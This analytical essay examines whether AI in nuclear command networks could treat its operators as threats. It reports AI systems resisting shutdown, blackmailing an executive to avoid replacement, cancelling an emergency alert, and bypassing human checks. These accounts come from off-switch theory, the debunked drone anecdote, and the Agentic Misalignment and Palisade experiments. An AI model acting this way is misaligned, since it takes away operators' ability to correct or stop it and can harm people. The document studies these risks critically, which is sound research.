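A system with a fixed objective behaves as in the bottom row. The link agent may be unsure whether the link will fail tonight, but it is certain that more minutes are better, because that is its objective. It therefore treats an engineer closing the link only as a loss of minutes, not as evidence that closing it is a good idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain what a human wants will defer to her only if she never makes a mistake.

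Overconfidence has the same effect. Suppose the system is 99 per cent confident, but plans like this one turn out right only 90 per cent of the time. It calculates an expected payoff of 8.9 and acts at once, but the actual average is −1. Waiting for the operator would have averaged 7.1. The operator is most useful when the system is confident and wrong, which is also when the system has a reason to bypass her. In 1960, a radar in Greenland mistook the Moon for a Soviet attack and reported 99.9 per cent certainty. A system with that confidence and these payoffs would not have waited for the staff who caught the mistake.

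But a false launch is far worse than −100 on a scale where success is worth 10. If we score a mistake at −1,000,000, the system should wait unless its confidence is above roughly 99.9999 per cent. Designers could therefore make a system defer almost always by setting a penalty that reflects how bad a mistake would be. This works only if the system's confidence is accurate to within one part in a million, and there have been far too few false alarms for anyone to check that.

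The human in the original paper is a little different from the operator in this example. She makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake and becomes more reliable as the stakes rise. If the robot's belief about the value of the plan follows a bell curve, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

In this formula μ is the robot's best estimate of the plan's value and σ² measures how uncertain that estimate is. E[π′] is how steeply, on average, the human's probability of allowing the plan rises as the plan gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot does better by waiting if Δ is positive. Uncertainty therefore favours waiting, provided the human can tell good plans from bad ones, while a strong opinion by the robot that the plan is good or bad favours not waiting. The paper's example of a human who can't tell is a toddler alone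 in a self-driving car, where an off switch would be a bad idea. A warning officer has better judgment than a toddler but may have only three minutes to decide, and it is doubtful that people become more reliable as the stakes rise if they also have less time. A constant error rate may be a more accurate assumption in that situation.

Later papers reach similar conclusions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human's judgment is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants. Even that uncertainty may not be enough, as the 99 per cent row shows.

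A system that is unsure about everything will also be of little use, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss of usefulness from uncertainty grows with the number of options the system has. Their model assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The model also assumes that the robot starts out with the aim of helping the human, but nobody yet knows how to give a learned system that aim reliably.

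### Doubts about the argument

Critics of the instrumental-goal argument mostly accept the mathematics but question how well it applies to real systems. Trained systems are not optimal. They learn habits that earned reward in training, and a system that never encountered an off switch there may have learned nothing about off switches. Turner and colleagues reply that the field of reinforcement learning aims to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones. That is true, but it doesn't establish how close they have come, and a policy could get much better at tracking satellites without getting any closer to the optimal policy for staying switched on.

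Designers also try to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour, so the share of all possible reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown may be a poor guide to the few that anyone would use. Turner and colleagues accept this, but think it may be hard to write a reward function that creates no bad incentives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives their reply some support. It points out that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn reward, sometimes by knowingly breaking rules, and that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training.

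In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that an agent's goals are random, and uses decision theory to work out what follows. He finds that rational agents with random desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep their desires unchanged and keep their options open. A bias here means only that a choice is more likely than it would otherwise be. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that his results give weak support at best to predictions of catastrophe. Defenders of those predictions can answer that a weak bias still matters if people deploy very many agents, or if one of them has access to something as dangerous as a nuclear network.

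Another philosopher, David Thorstad, argues that many agents may find some power useful without pursuing it to the point of disempowering humanity. This seems right as a criticism of the general argument, but it is less reassuring in NC3, where an agent could do great harm with little power, perhaps just by holding back a message for ten minutes. The philosopher Christian Tarsney sees some truth in the claim that power is a common instrumental goal, but doubts that it helps much with prediction, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options would give it more power until we know what it is trying to do. He thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and an agent that manages a satellite link is very far from having that chance.

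These objections weaken the argument but don't refute it. It is still a good reason to expect some agents to resist shutdown under some conditions, but it is a poor way to estimate how many will, or how strongly. Experiments on shutdown resistance are better for that.

The argument for self-protection does not apply to a program that does not plan. A threat classifier does not compare possible futures, so it cannot conclude that staying on is better than being shut off. Its training also gave it no reason to stay on, because engineers adjusted it to make fewer mistakes on recorded examples, and its answers did not change those examples. More computing power might make it more accurate but would not give it a preference about the result. A classifier could be part of an agent that does plan, however, and the argument would then apply to the agent.

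### Would self-protection favour an attack?

If an agent in NC3 does protect its own operation, most of its options are quiet, such as copying itself to another machine or sending the engineers a misleading report. Rendall and colleagues expect that an AI far more capable than any human could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it on. It might also break into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage.

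A nuclear strike would be a poor way for an agent to keep itself running. The people who could shut it down are an engineer with access to the server and an official who can cancel the programme. Missiles fired at another country would remove neither of them, and the retaliation might destroy the network the agent runs on. Threatening to launch could be more useful to the agent than launching, because people might leave it running to prevent a launch. Turner and colleagues suspect that agents that seek power will often do so at the expense of others, but they say there is no formal understanding yet of whether or when this is so.

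In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein makes the most developed case that conflict between humans and AI could turn violent. He starts from the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why states fight even though fighting is wasteful. In the model, two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they go to war, part of the pot is destroyed and the winner takes the rest. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and the war destroys 20 per cent of the pot, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Both would do better by agreeing to any split between 40:60 and 60:40. Opposite goals are therefore not enough, in this model, to explain why two sides go to war.

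One such explanation is that the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 0.56 of the pot from war, and no division can give both sides that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI, because they have never fought a war and tests of AI systems do not show how likely either side is to win. Many people may also assume that machines will always be docile, and so see nothing to bargain about.

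A shift in power can also prevent a deal. Suppose the AI side has a 30 per cent chance of winning now and will have a 70 per cent chance next year. Humans can expect 0.56 from a war now but only 0.24 from a war next year, so they have a reason to attack early. The AI side can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack first. Goldstein expects such shifts because AI capabilities grow quickly and sometimes jump. An off switch makes the problem worse, because accepting one is a loss of power. If the AI side agrees to a switch in return for a concession, it cannot hold the humans to the bargain afterwards.

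Finally, Goldstein worries that a war would be hard to limit once it started. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only for a side that expects it from the other. Human enemies can limit a war at recognisable lines, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, and each has cities and civilians that the other could attack in return. AI systems may have no such lines and no cities or civilians, so humans would have little to offer in exchange for having their own spared.

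Goldstein writes about artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most human work. He assumes that these systems have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and have about as much power as humanity. He notes that much weaker systems would pose little risk. An agent that helps run a command network does not meet these assumptions, because it has no forces of its own and could not realistically win a war. His argument therefore has little bearing on the AI that governments might put into NC3 in the next few years.

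In the bargaining model, a side whose power is about to decline has a reason to act early. This could apply to an agent that had gained control of weapons belonging to others, because it would lose that power once its operators noticed. The model doesn't predict whether the agent would use the weapons, threaten to use them or do neither, since that depends on the agent's objective.

Rendall and colleagues describe a similar trap. Humans fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI plans for the possibility that this fear will lead them to shut it down. Each side might then gain by striking first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. People will often be unable to tell whether an AI is protecting itself from them or preparing to harm them, and this is one way a system with no hostility could come to treat people as threats. But the AI has a reason to strike first only if it expects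 the strike to work, and a nuclear strike would not work against an engineer who can switch it off.

### Machines that need people

An AI system runs on chips in a building that draws electricity, and people make the chips, maintain the building and run the power stations. A system that needs all this to keep running has a strong reason not to destroy it. In *The Petrov guardrail*, a newspaper blog post, Ramirez, an ophthalmologist who writes about AI, expects that a system set to maintain strategic stability would avoid all-out nuclear war because the war would ruin the power grids, communications and factories it needs. Goldstein suggests that nuclear weapons might threaten AI systems no more than other weapons do. This seems to understate the danger to AI systems, at least while they depend on large data centres and a working grid.

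A 2025 RAND study led by Michael Vermeer examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. It concluded that AI would need four things to do so by any of these means: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems such as weapons, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep going without human maintenance. The last requirement is the dependence argument again, since a system that cannot survive without people would fail before the last survivors died.

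In the nuclear scenario, the researchers supposed that an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, and concluded that even this would probably not kill everyone. People are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all, there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland, and smoke from burning cities would block less sunlight than the debris from the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs. The researchers did not rule out extinction, but judged it very hard to achieve.

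This offers little reassurance about NC3. Starting a war that kills a billion people, though short of extinction, would take much less than the RAND study's four requirements. The system would only need to cause a launch, which it could do without aiming to kill anyone or being able to outlast humanity.

The dependence argument also works only if the system's predictions include its own need for electricity and spare parts. It is weaker for limited attacks, and Ramirez warns that a system that avoids total war might still judge a smaller crisis worth the risk. If robots one day maintain power stations and chip factories, the argument will lose most of its force.

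Whether a system would attack to protect itself also depends on how far ahead it plans. An agent whose task ends in an hour doesn't need the power grid after that, so its dependence on people does little to restrain it, but it also has little reason to protect itself beyond that hour. An agent that gives the distant future as much weight as the present has the strongest reason to avoid shutdown, as in the theorem of Turner and colleagues, but it would also lose the most if the grid were ruined. So an agent that valued its survival enough to fight for it would usually have a good reason not to use nuclear weapons.

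### A system with nothing to lose

Some people worry about the opposite, that AI will care too little about its own survival. The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war*, an opinion piece, argues that the human desire to survive opens the way to diplomacy, and that AI has no such desire. Deterrence works by threatening something the other side values. During the Cold War, each superpower could count on the other's leaders wanting to live and to have a country left to govern. Threatening to destroy a machine would not deter it if it were indifferent to its own destruction.

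The two worries are compatible because they can apply to different systems. The link agent protects itself because its task will take years. An automatic launch system has finished its task once the missiles are in the air, so operating after that would not serve its objective. Most software, like a smoke alarm, has no objective that its survival could serve, so it has no reason to protect itself.

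An enemy could deter a system that is indifferent to its own survival by threatening its objective. A system designed to keep a satellite link open would count losing the link against an action, even if it gave no weight to its own existence. Ramirez makes a similar point about moral limits, that a human leader may refuse to consider a nuclear strike at all, whereas an optimising system will reject one only if the strike lowers its score. If its designers count only military advantage, a strike that kills millions may score well. They could include those deaths in the score, or forbid the strike outright, but they would have to do so correctly and in advance.

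For now, deterrence is aimed at people. An enemy that wants to prevent an American launch has to frighten the president, and it makes no difference whether the military's computers can be frightened. A machine's indifference to losses matters fully only if a government lets the machine decide whether to launch. It matters less if the machine compares options for the president, but software that leaves out what the country would lose will still make a strike look better than it is.

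## How a system could count its own operators as threats through error or design

A system can also work against its operators without trying to protect itself. It might wrongly label them as hostile, earn a better score by bypassing them, or treat their silence as a sign that an enemy has killed them. A few lines of ordinary code are enough to cause some of these failures.

### When the classifier watches the crew

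Security software, unlike a program that sorts missile tracks, classifies the people who use the network. Spies and saboteurs may have valid passwords, so a program that looks for them has to assess the operators.

Suppose a command network has such a program. For each session, it records facts such as the login time, the terminal and the files the operator opened, and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means the session resembles hostile ones. The program flags any session that scores above a threshold, say 0.9. Lowering the threshold catches more saboteurs but also flags more honest operators.

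When saboteurs are rare, even an excellent classifier will mostly flag honest people. For illustration, suppose that 1 session in 100,000 is hostile, and that the program catches 99 per cent of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. Ten million sessions would then give these results:

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

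Only about 1 per cent of the flagged sessions are hostile, but a commander who hears that the program catches 99 per cent of saboteurs may assume that a flagged operator is almost certainly a saboteur.

How much this matters depends on what a flag does. If the network has 1,000 sessions a day and a flag locks the operator out automatically, about one honest person will lose access every day. This may still be a sensible policy, because at these odds it does more good than harm as long as missing a saboteur is more than about a hundred times as bad as locking out an honest operator. On a quiet day, a lockout delays an operator by ten minutes, and the policy easily meets that condition. In a crisis, the person locked out may be the officer who has to pass on a warning, and the policy could do more harm than the saboteurs.

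A crisis would also produce more false flags, because people would log in at three in the morning, use backup terminals and open files they had never needed before. If the false-flag rate rose from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the program would lock out honest people in about 50 of every thousand sessions, possibly within the same few hours. To them, the system would appear to be treating its operators as threats.

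If a flag only alerts a guard, a phone call usually clears up a mistake. But the guard will investigate about a hundred honest people for every saboteur and may stop taking the alerts seriously. He may also run out of time. If he needs ten minutes to check an alert but has only three, he must either lock the operator out or let her carry on, without knowing which is right. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND paper on accidental US-Russian war, makes a similar point about missile warnings. In a crisis, even a low-level alarm becomes dangerous if staff can't finish checking it before leaders have to decide.

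The obvious remedy is to add a second test that uses different evidence, such as door records. If the second test were as accurate as the first and their errors were unrelated, about 91 per cent of the sessions that both tests flagged would be hostile. But it is hard to keep the errors unrelated. Barrett notes that requiring satellites and radar to agree does not screen out errors that arise outside both, like the faulty computer chip that caused a false warning of a missile attack on the United States in 1980. A crisis that changes how everyone behaves could cause errors in both tests at once. A simpler safeguard is to hand a flagged operator's work to a second officer, so that a false flag does not leave the post empty.

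An engineer can read a fixed rule, such as "flag anyone who opens targeting files from an unlisted terminal", and predict when it will go wrong. A learned classifier might catch a saboteur who breaks no written rule, but because there are few real saboteurs to learn from, it may mostly learn to flag unusual behaviour, which is a poor sign of sabotage in a crisis. If engineers record every locked-out session as hostile without checking, and retrain the classifier on those records, the next version will learn to repeat the last one's mistakes. A learned classifier may well do better than fixed rules in normal times and worse in an emergency.

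### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about what he described as a simulated test. In his account, an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying enemy air defences, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes told it not to attack. The Irish Times' *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023) quotes him as saying that the drone then killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". Hamilton said, as PolitiFact also reports, that when trainers taught the drone not to kill the operator, it instead destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

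None of this happened. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which held the conference, added a correction to its website on 2 June. Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. He told the society that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated", as TWZ's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test* reports. He still said that the outcome was plausible and that nobody would need to run the experiment to see this.

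The story therefore only illustrates how a bad scoring rule could reward a drone for attacking its operator. It isn't evidence that any drone has done so, or of how likely such an attack would be. Suppose there are 30 missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on 10 of them. A drone that obeys and destroys the other 20 scores 200, while one that kills the operator and destroys every site scores 300. If the designers deduct 50 points for killing the operator, the drone still scores 250 by killing her. A penalty of 500 would protect her, but destroying the tower and then every site would still score 300. The designers could add penalties for destroying the tower and for jamming the radio, but they would have to anticipate every such trick.

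A better scoring rule would give points only for sites that the operator has approved. The drone would then gain nothing by killing her or cutting her off, because she could no longer approve sites. But it would still gain if she approved more of them, so it would have a reason to make harmless sites look dangerous. Designers can also put the weapon release outside the AI's control, so that the weapon fires only on a coded approval that the AI cannot produce. This would stop the drone from firing without approval even if the scoring were badly designed.

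The story makes sense only if the drone may attack unless a human tells it not to, which puts the human on the loop rather than in it. If the drone needed approval for each strike, destroying the tower would leave it unable to attack anything. Requiring approval would remove the reason to attack the operator or the tower, but an enemy could then disarm the drone by jamming its radio. Militaries therefore have a reason to want weapons that keep working when nobody can reach them.

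Learning makes this kind of failure much worse. A drone that followed a fixed rule to attack approved sites would never discover that killing the operator could raise its score. A drone trained by trial and error might discover this, but only if the simulation let it attack the operator. An agent able to plan might work it out without trying it first.

In NC3, the same failure would probably be much less dramatic. An agent might forward warning reports to Strategic Command and earn a better score for forwarding them faster. If an analyst lowered that score by holding back doubtful reports to check them, the agent could raise it by marking reports as urgent so that they skip her desk. Nobody would be hurt, but the reports would no longer get her check. Her superiors might take a long time to notice, because the figures they watched would have improved. The designers could include accuracy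 in the score, but they have no real nuclear attacks to measure it on. A safer solution is to make it impossible for the agent to bypass the analyst.

### What Perimeter was meant to do

Soviet planners, who feared a strike that would wipe out their leadership, faced the problem of silence on a much larger scale. Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was part of their solution.

Podvig (2025) describes the procedure in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If warning of an attack came, the top political and military leaders would confer over a secure network and could issue a "preliminary command". This command opened the channels that would carry a launch order but did not order a launch, so leaders could issue it even if the warning was uncertain. They would then wait for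 proof, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and could still decide not to retaliate.

The preliminary command also gave a reserve command post authority to launch, but only under certain conditions. As Podvig describes them, three things had to be true:

1. The leaders had issued the preliminary command.
2. There was confirmation of nuclear explosions. Barrett lists light, radioactivity, seismic shocks and air pressure among the things the sensors measured.
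3. The post had established the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

The reserve post could then use Perimeter's command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit the launch order to missiles in their silos. The order would bypass every level of command in between, including the missile crews.

### Who was left to decide?

Accounts disagree about what would happen once all the conditions were met. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and said that American officials had confirmed key details. He described an almost fully automatic process in which electronic devices would register the explosions and the break in communications, put together a launch order with unlock codes, and send it to the rockets. A small team would be present only to carry out "certain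 mechanical procedures". Blair (2014) still wrote of an apparatus that "automated retaliation".

Podvig disagrees. He says that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation and decide, although nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew of the reserve post had. In the 1980s, officials did discuss an automatic mode that they would have switched on in a crisis after warning the enemy. According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that the idea had too little support among the leaders and that the system never operated automatically.

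One of these documents appears in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on Podvig's website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention. He probably would not have complained if the country already had one. Blair's most striking evidence is a test in November 1984, when a rocket relayed a launch order to a long-range missile, which then launched. The test is evidence that missiles could launch without their local crews, which Podvig accepts, but it is not evidence that a machine could decide to send the order.

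Podvig's account is therefore the more convincing, though his evidence mainly concerns the Soviet period and much of the record is missing. Today's system may differ. Russian media have reported that Perimeter has been modernised, according to the blog post *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, but Podvig expects that the basic procedures have not changed.

The dispute affects what Perimeter is a precedent for. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and The Moscow Times (2020) refers to reports that it would trigger launches automatically. If Podvig is right, Perimeter is instead a precedent for giving launch authority to a small crew when certain conditions are met. It also shows that the Soviet leadership considered full automation and did not adopt it.

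Even on Podvig's account, the remaining humans would have been poorly placed to judge. Barrett imagines an official in a bunker near Moscow who feels a blast, sees that the sensors have registered a nuclear explosion and finds the lines to headquarters dead. His console shows that all the signs of a nuclear attack are present and that he can launch within the next hour. In this scenario, terrorists set off the bomb and have also attacked the Washington area, but he has no way to learn either fact. Although he is a human in the loop, he has little information beyond the sensor readings.

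### Telling a disconnection from an attack

A backup system that takes over when the leaders are dead has to infer their deaths from the loss of their signals. But signals also stop when a cable fails, hackers break into the network, or engineers disconnect the system for repairs. They would also stop if the leaders decided the system was too dangerous and cut it off.

If the system counted silence alone as an attack, anyone who disconnected it would give it the evidence that leads to a launch. It could not distinguish its own operators from an enemy. This could happen with the system following its instructions correctly, without a fault in its software or a wish to survive.

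Perimeter's other conditions were a sensible way to avoid this. Cutting the line in peacetime would do nothing, because the leaders had not issued the preliminary command. In a crisis, it would do nothing unless the sensors also detected nuclear explosions. The remaining danger is that something other than an attack could produce both the silence and the signs of an explosion.

Barrett examines this danger with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. One possible cause is a meteoroid. About eight asteroids a year explode above Earth with the energy of at least 1,000 tons of TNT. If they are equally likely to explode anywhere, one will do so within 50 kilometres of Moscow only about once in 8,000 years. The risk is very small, because to cause the accident the explosion would also have to coincide with a crisis and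 a loss of communications.

A single nuclear bomb near Moscow is a greater worry because it could set off the sensors and cut the cables at once. The two conditions therefore aren't independent, and requiring both offers less protection than it seems to. Barrett also considers an attack by a third country, such as China, which might well strike communications at the same time. In these cases Russia would have been attacked, but the system could lead it to retaliate against the wrong country.

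The American officers who held launch authority in advance faced the same ambiguity without a machine. Blair reports that they could use that authority after losing contact with national leaders and seeing signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. But a general who suspects a mistake can turn on a radio, call another base or wait, while a program can do these things only if someone planned for them beforehand.

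Engineers could make a deliberate disconnection easier to recognise. Before cutting the line, leaders could send a coded message telling the system to stand down. But an enemy who stole the code could disarm the country, so designers would be tempted to make the message very hard to send, and leaders might then be unable to send it quickly. It might be better to have the system's authority to retaliate expire. If leaders switched the system on for twelve hours at a time, it could still retaliate against a strike during those hours. If an accident cut the system off, or its operators did so on purpose, it would return to its harmless state when the time ran out. An enemy might try to keep the leaders out of contact until then, but that would be much harder than killing them in a surprise attack.

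There is also a respectable case for Perimeter. Thompson (2009) argued in *Wired* that it gave the Soviet leaders time. If radar showed an ominous but unclear signal, they could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. Barrett also reports the view that such a system could be less dangerous than launching on warning, because leaders who trust it feel less pressure to fire before their weapons are destroyed. This seems right as long as leaders switch it on only in a crisis and a person makes the final decision. The argument depends only on assurance that someone will be able to retaliate, so it gives no reason to remove that person from the decision.

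Machine learning could help such a system tell a nuclear explosion from something that resembles one. In October 1990 American satellites detected an explosion over the Pacific that looked as if it might be nuclear, and the Defense Department took several months to establish that it had been an asteroid. Engineers have recordings of both nuclear tests and asteroid explosions, so they could train a classifier to tell them apart and test it on examples it has not seen.

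They have no such examples for the question of whether an enemy has destroyed the leadership. Podvig reports that Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Engineers would find it hard to show that a system with three fixed conditions meets that standard, but they can at least list the ways each condition might fail. Nobody could show that a learned system that judged the whole situation meets it.

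Such a system might also combine all the evidence into one score, as the classifier for operator sessions does. Perimeter's fixed conditions could not be met without explosions, but in a combined score, enough silence could make up for their absence. If every line went dead during a tense week, the score might pass the threshold without a single explosion, and the operators might have cut the lines themselves to shut the system down.

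## What happens when language models are told they will be replaced or shut down

Unlike a program with fixed conditions, a language model can understand a notice that its operators are about to switch it off, because the notice is text like any other. Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments in which a model learns that people will replace it or shut it down and has some way to prevent this. These are the closest tests so far of whether a system would treat people as a danger to its own operation. The experiments involve fictional people and take place in simulated offices and on test computers.

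### The executive with a secret

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks) for its Claude 4 models. In one test, Claude Opus 4 could read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic published a longer study, *Agentic Misalignment*, the following month. In a blog post of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic tested 16 models and found that the problem was not limited to its own.

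In the longer study, the model handled a company's email by itself. Its instructions gave it a goal, such as serving American interests, and the emails revealed that an executive named Kyle was about to have it wiped. They also revealed that he was having an affair. Nobody suggested blackmail to the model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some typical reasoning, in which the model wrote that being wiped would end its ability to serve American interests, so it had to prevent this, and that the affair gave it the most effective leverage. This reasoning closely follows the theory of instrumental goals.

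Fortune (2025) reported the results for five leading models, all since replaced by newer ones. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

In another scenario, the executive was in mortal danger, and the models could cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him. Some models cancelled it, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists murder among the harms from the earlier study. Anthropic itself called the scenario "extremely contrived".

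Anthropic also varied the blackmail scenario to find out what caused the behaviour. The original version gave the model two possible motives: the threat of replacement and a conflict between its goal and the company's new plans. Either motive alone led many models to do harm, and when both were removed, the models mostly behaved well. Most models still blackmailed the executive when the emails said that the new system had exactly the same goals and performed better.

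The theory does not predict that last result, because a better successor would have served the same goals. Some models wrote that they did not trust the description of the successor, and others simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic thought the cause was probably a mix of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

Telling the models not to endanger anyone or use private affairs as leverage reduced the harmful behaviour but did not stop it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test. This suggests that models don't misbehave only because they recognise that they are being tested, though a model's remark that a situation is real is weak evidence of what it would do in a real office.

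### Stopping in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI agents, tested whether a model lets a computer shut it down before it has finished its work. This is a simpler test than blackmail, which requires a victim with a secret. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the experiment, which covered thirteen models, including several from 2025.

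Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it received a message warning that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When Palisade also told the models to allow the shutdown, o3 resisted in 2 per cent of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Told to comply even if this interrupted its task, Grok 4 resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instructions put shutdown above everything else.

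Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated a version of the test in 2025 and concluded that the instructions were ambiguous. The model was supposed to solve all the problems but also accept a shutdown that would prevent this, with no indication of which instruction took priority. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning often raised the possibility that getting around the shutdown was the real puzzle. The researchers then stated that shutdown took priority and explained exactly how to comply. Thorstad reports that this eliminated the resistance in all three models they tested, even when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them.

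The DeepMind researchers also tried shutting the models down after they had submitted their answers, and all three complied every time. This suggests that any earlier resistance came from trying to finish the task, because a drive to survive would have given the models just as much reason to resist afterward.

Those who worry about shutdown resistance can accept all this, since the theory of instrumental goals never required a separate drive to survive. The two sides largely agree that the models were trying to complete their task, but disagree about how reassuring that is. DeepMind's result is reassuring about these models, because a sentence or two was enough to change what they did. Those who worry can reply that operators won't foresee every conflict and won't always word their instructions precisely enough to settle it. Palisade's own clarifications were less precise than DeepMind's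 and worked less well.

A perfect score also does not rule out rare failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs with the clearest instructions, but if its true failure rate were 0.3 per cent, about one in twenty sets of 1,000 runs would still contain no failures.

Thorstad gives further reasons not to infer too much from Palisade's work. Nobody in the experiment would have been harmed if the model had kept running, and it was a single study of a single task. He also says the problem lay largely with one model, Grok 4, but that is true only of the results with improved instructions. With a plain warning, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

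Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found the same pattern in a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which it tested in October 2026 with a similar series of maths problems. The model disabled the shutdown in 39 per cent of trials when it received only a warning, and in 2.56 per cent when it was clearly instructed to allow the shutdown, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*. Fangcun AI also found this version safer in many respects than DeepSeek's earlier models. The finding now comes from more than one group of researchers and more than one generation of models, but still mostly from one kind of task.

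### Was it only a story?

The blackmail scenario seems contrived. A handful of emails reveal the affair, the deadline and the man with the power to wipe the model, and few other courses of action would save the model. Critics say that this tells us little about ordinary use, where a model would rarely find both a threat to itself and the means to blackmail someone, and could usually raise an objection with someone. Defenders reply that the tests were meant to find out whether models would ever do such things, and that even rare situations will occur if enough agents are at work. Both points are reasonable. The 96 per cent figure describes the results for one set of emails and does not estimate the chance that an office assistant will turn to blackmail.

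It is less clear that a contrived story makes models behave worse. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) paired goals with harms and presented the same choice to one older open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in several ways, from a short two-answer question to a simulated mailbox. Adding a fictional background made the model more likely to refuse the harmful act. It did harm more often when it acted through software tools instead of answering in words, and less often when it had to discover the conflict for itself.

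Harm was rare in the simulated mailbox mainly because the model often never reached the point of either doing it or refusing, so the low rate is not a sign of restraint. A low rate of harm in a realistic test may mean only that the model didn't get far enough to face the choice, and a more capable model might.

Another explanation is that the models were playing a part they had learned from fiction. In May 2026 Anthropic blamed "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving", as heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports. Kutasov and colleagues report that almost all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation the model treated its instructions as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test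 when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

Researchers also trained experimental models on documents about how Claude should behave and on stories about AIs that act well. The stories were not about blackmail, but this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This fits the explanation that models threaten people because computers do so in stories, but doesn't prove it, since good examples might reduce blackmail whatever its cause. If the explanation is right, a model could be dangerous without a survival drive. The training text also includes *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, so a model with a role in a missile warning network may have learned from stories in which a computer in a similar role endangers people.

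Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which could make it seem more or less likely to resist shutdown than it really is. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have resisted partly because it took the warning for a puzzle. A model might also behave well because it suspects that it is being watched.

An experiment with an imaginary armed delivery robot points to the second possibility. Researchers posted it on an online forum on 30 November 2026, and the Romanian news article *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* describes it. In one scenario, a man was beating a warehouse worker. GPT-5.6 shot the attacker in seven of ten runs when its instructions were only to deliver a parcel, and in one of ten when the researchers added that the events were a simulation. If this is typical, tests that models recognise as tests will make them look safer than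 they are.

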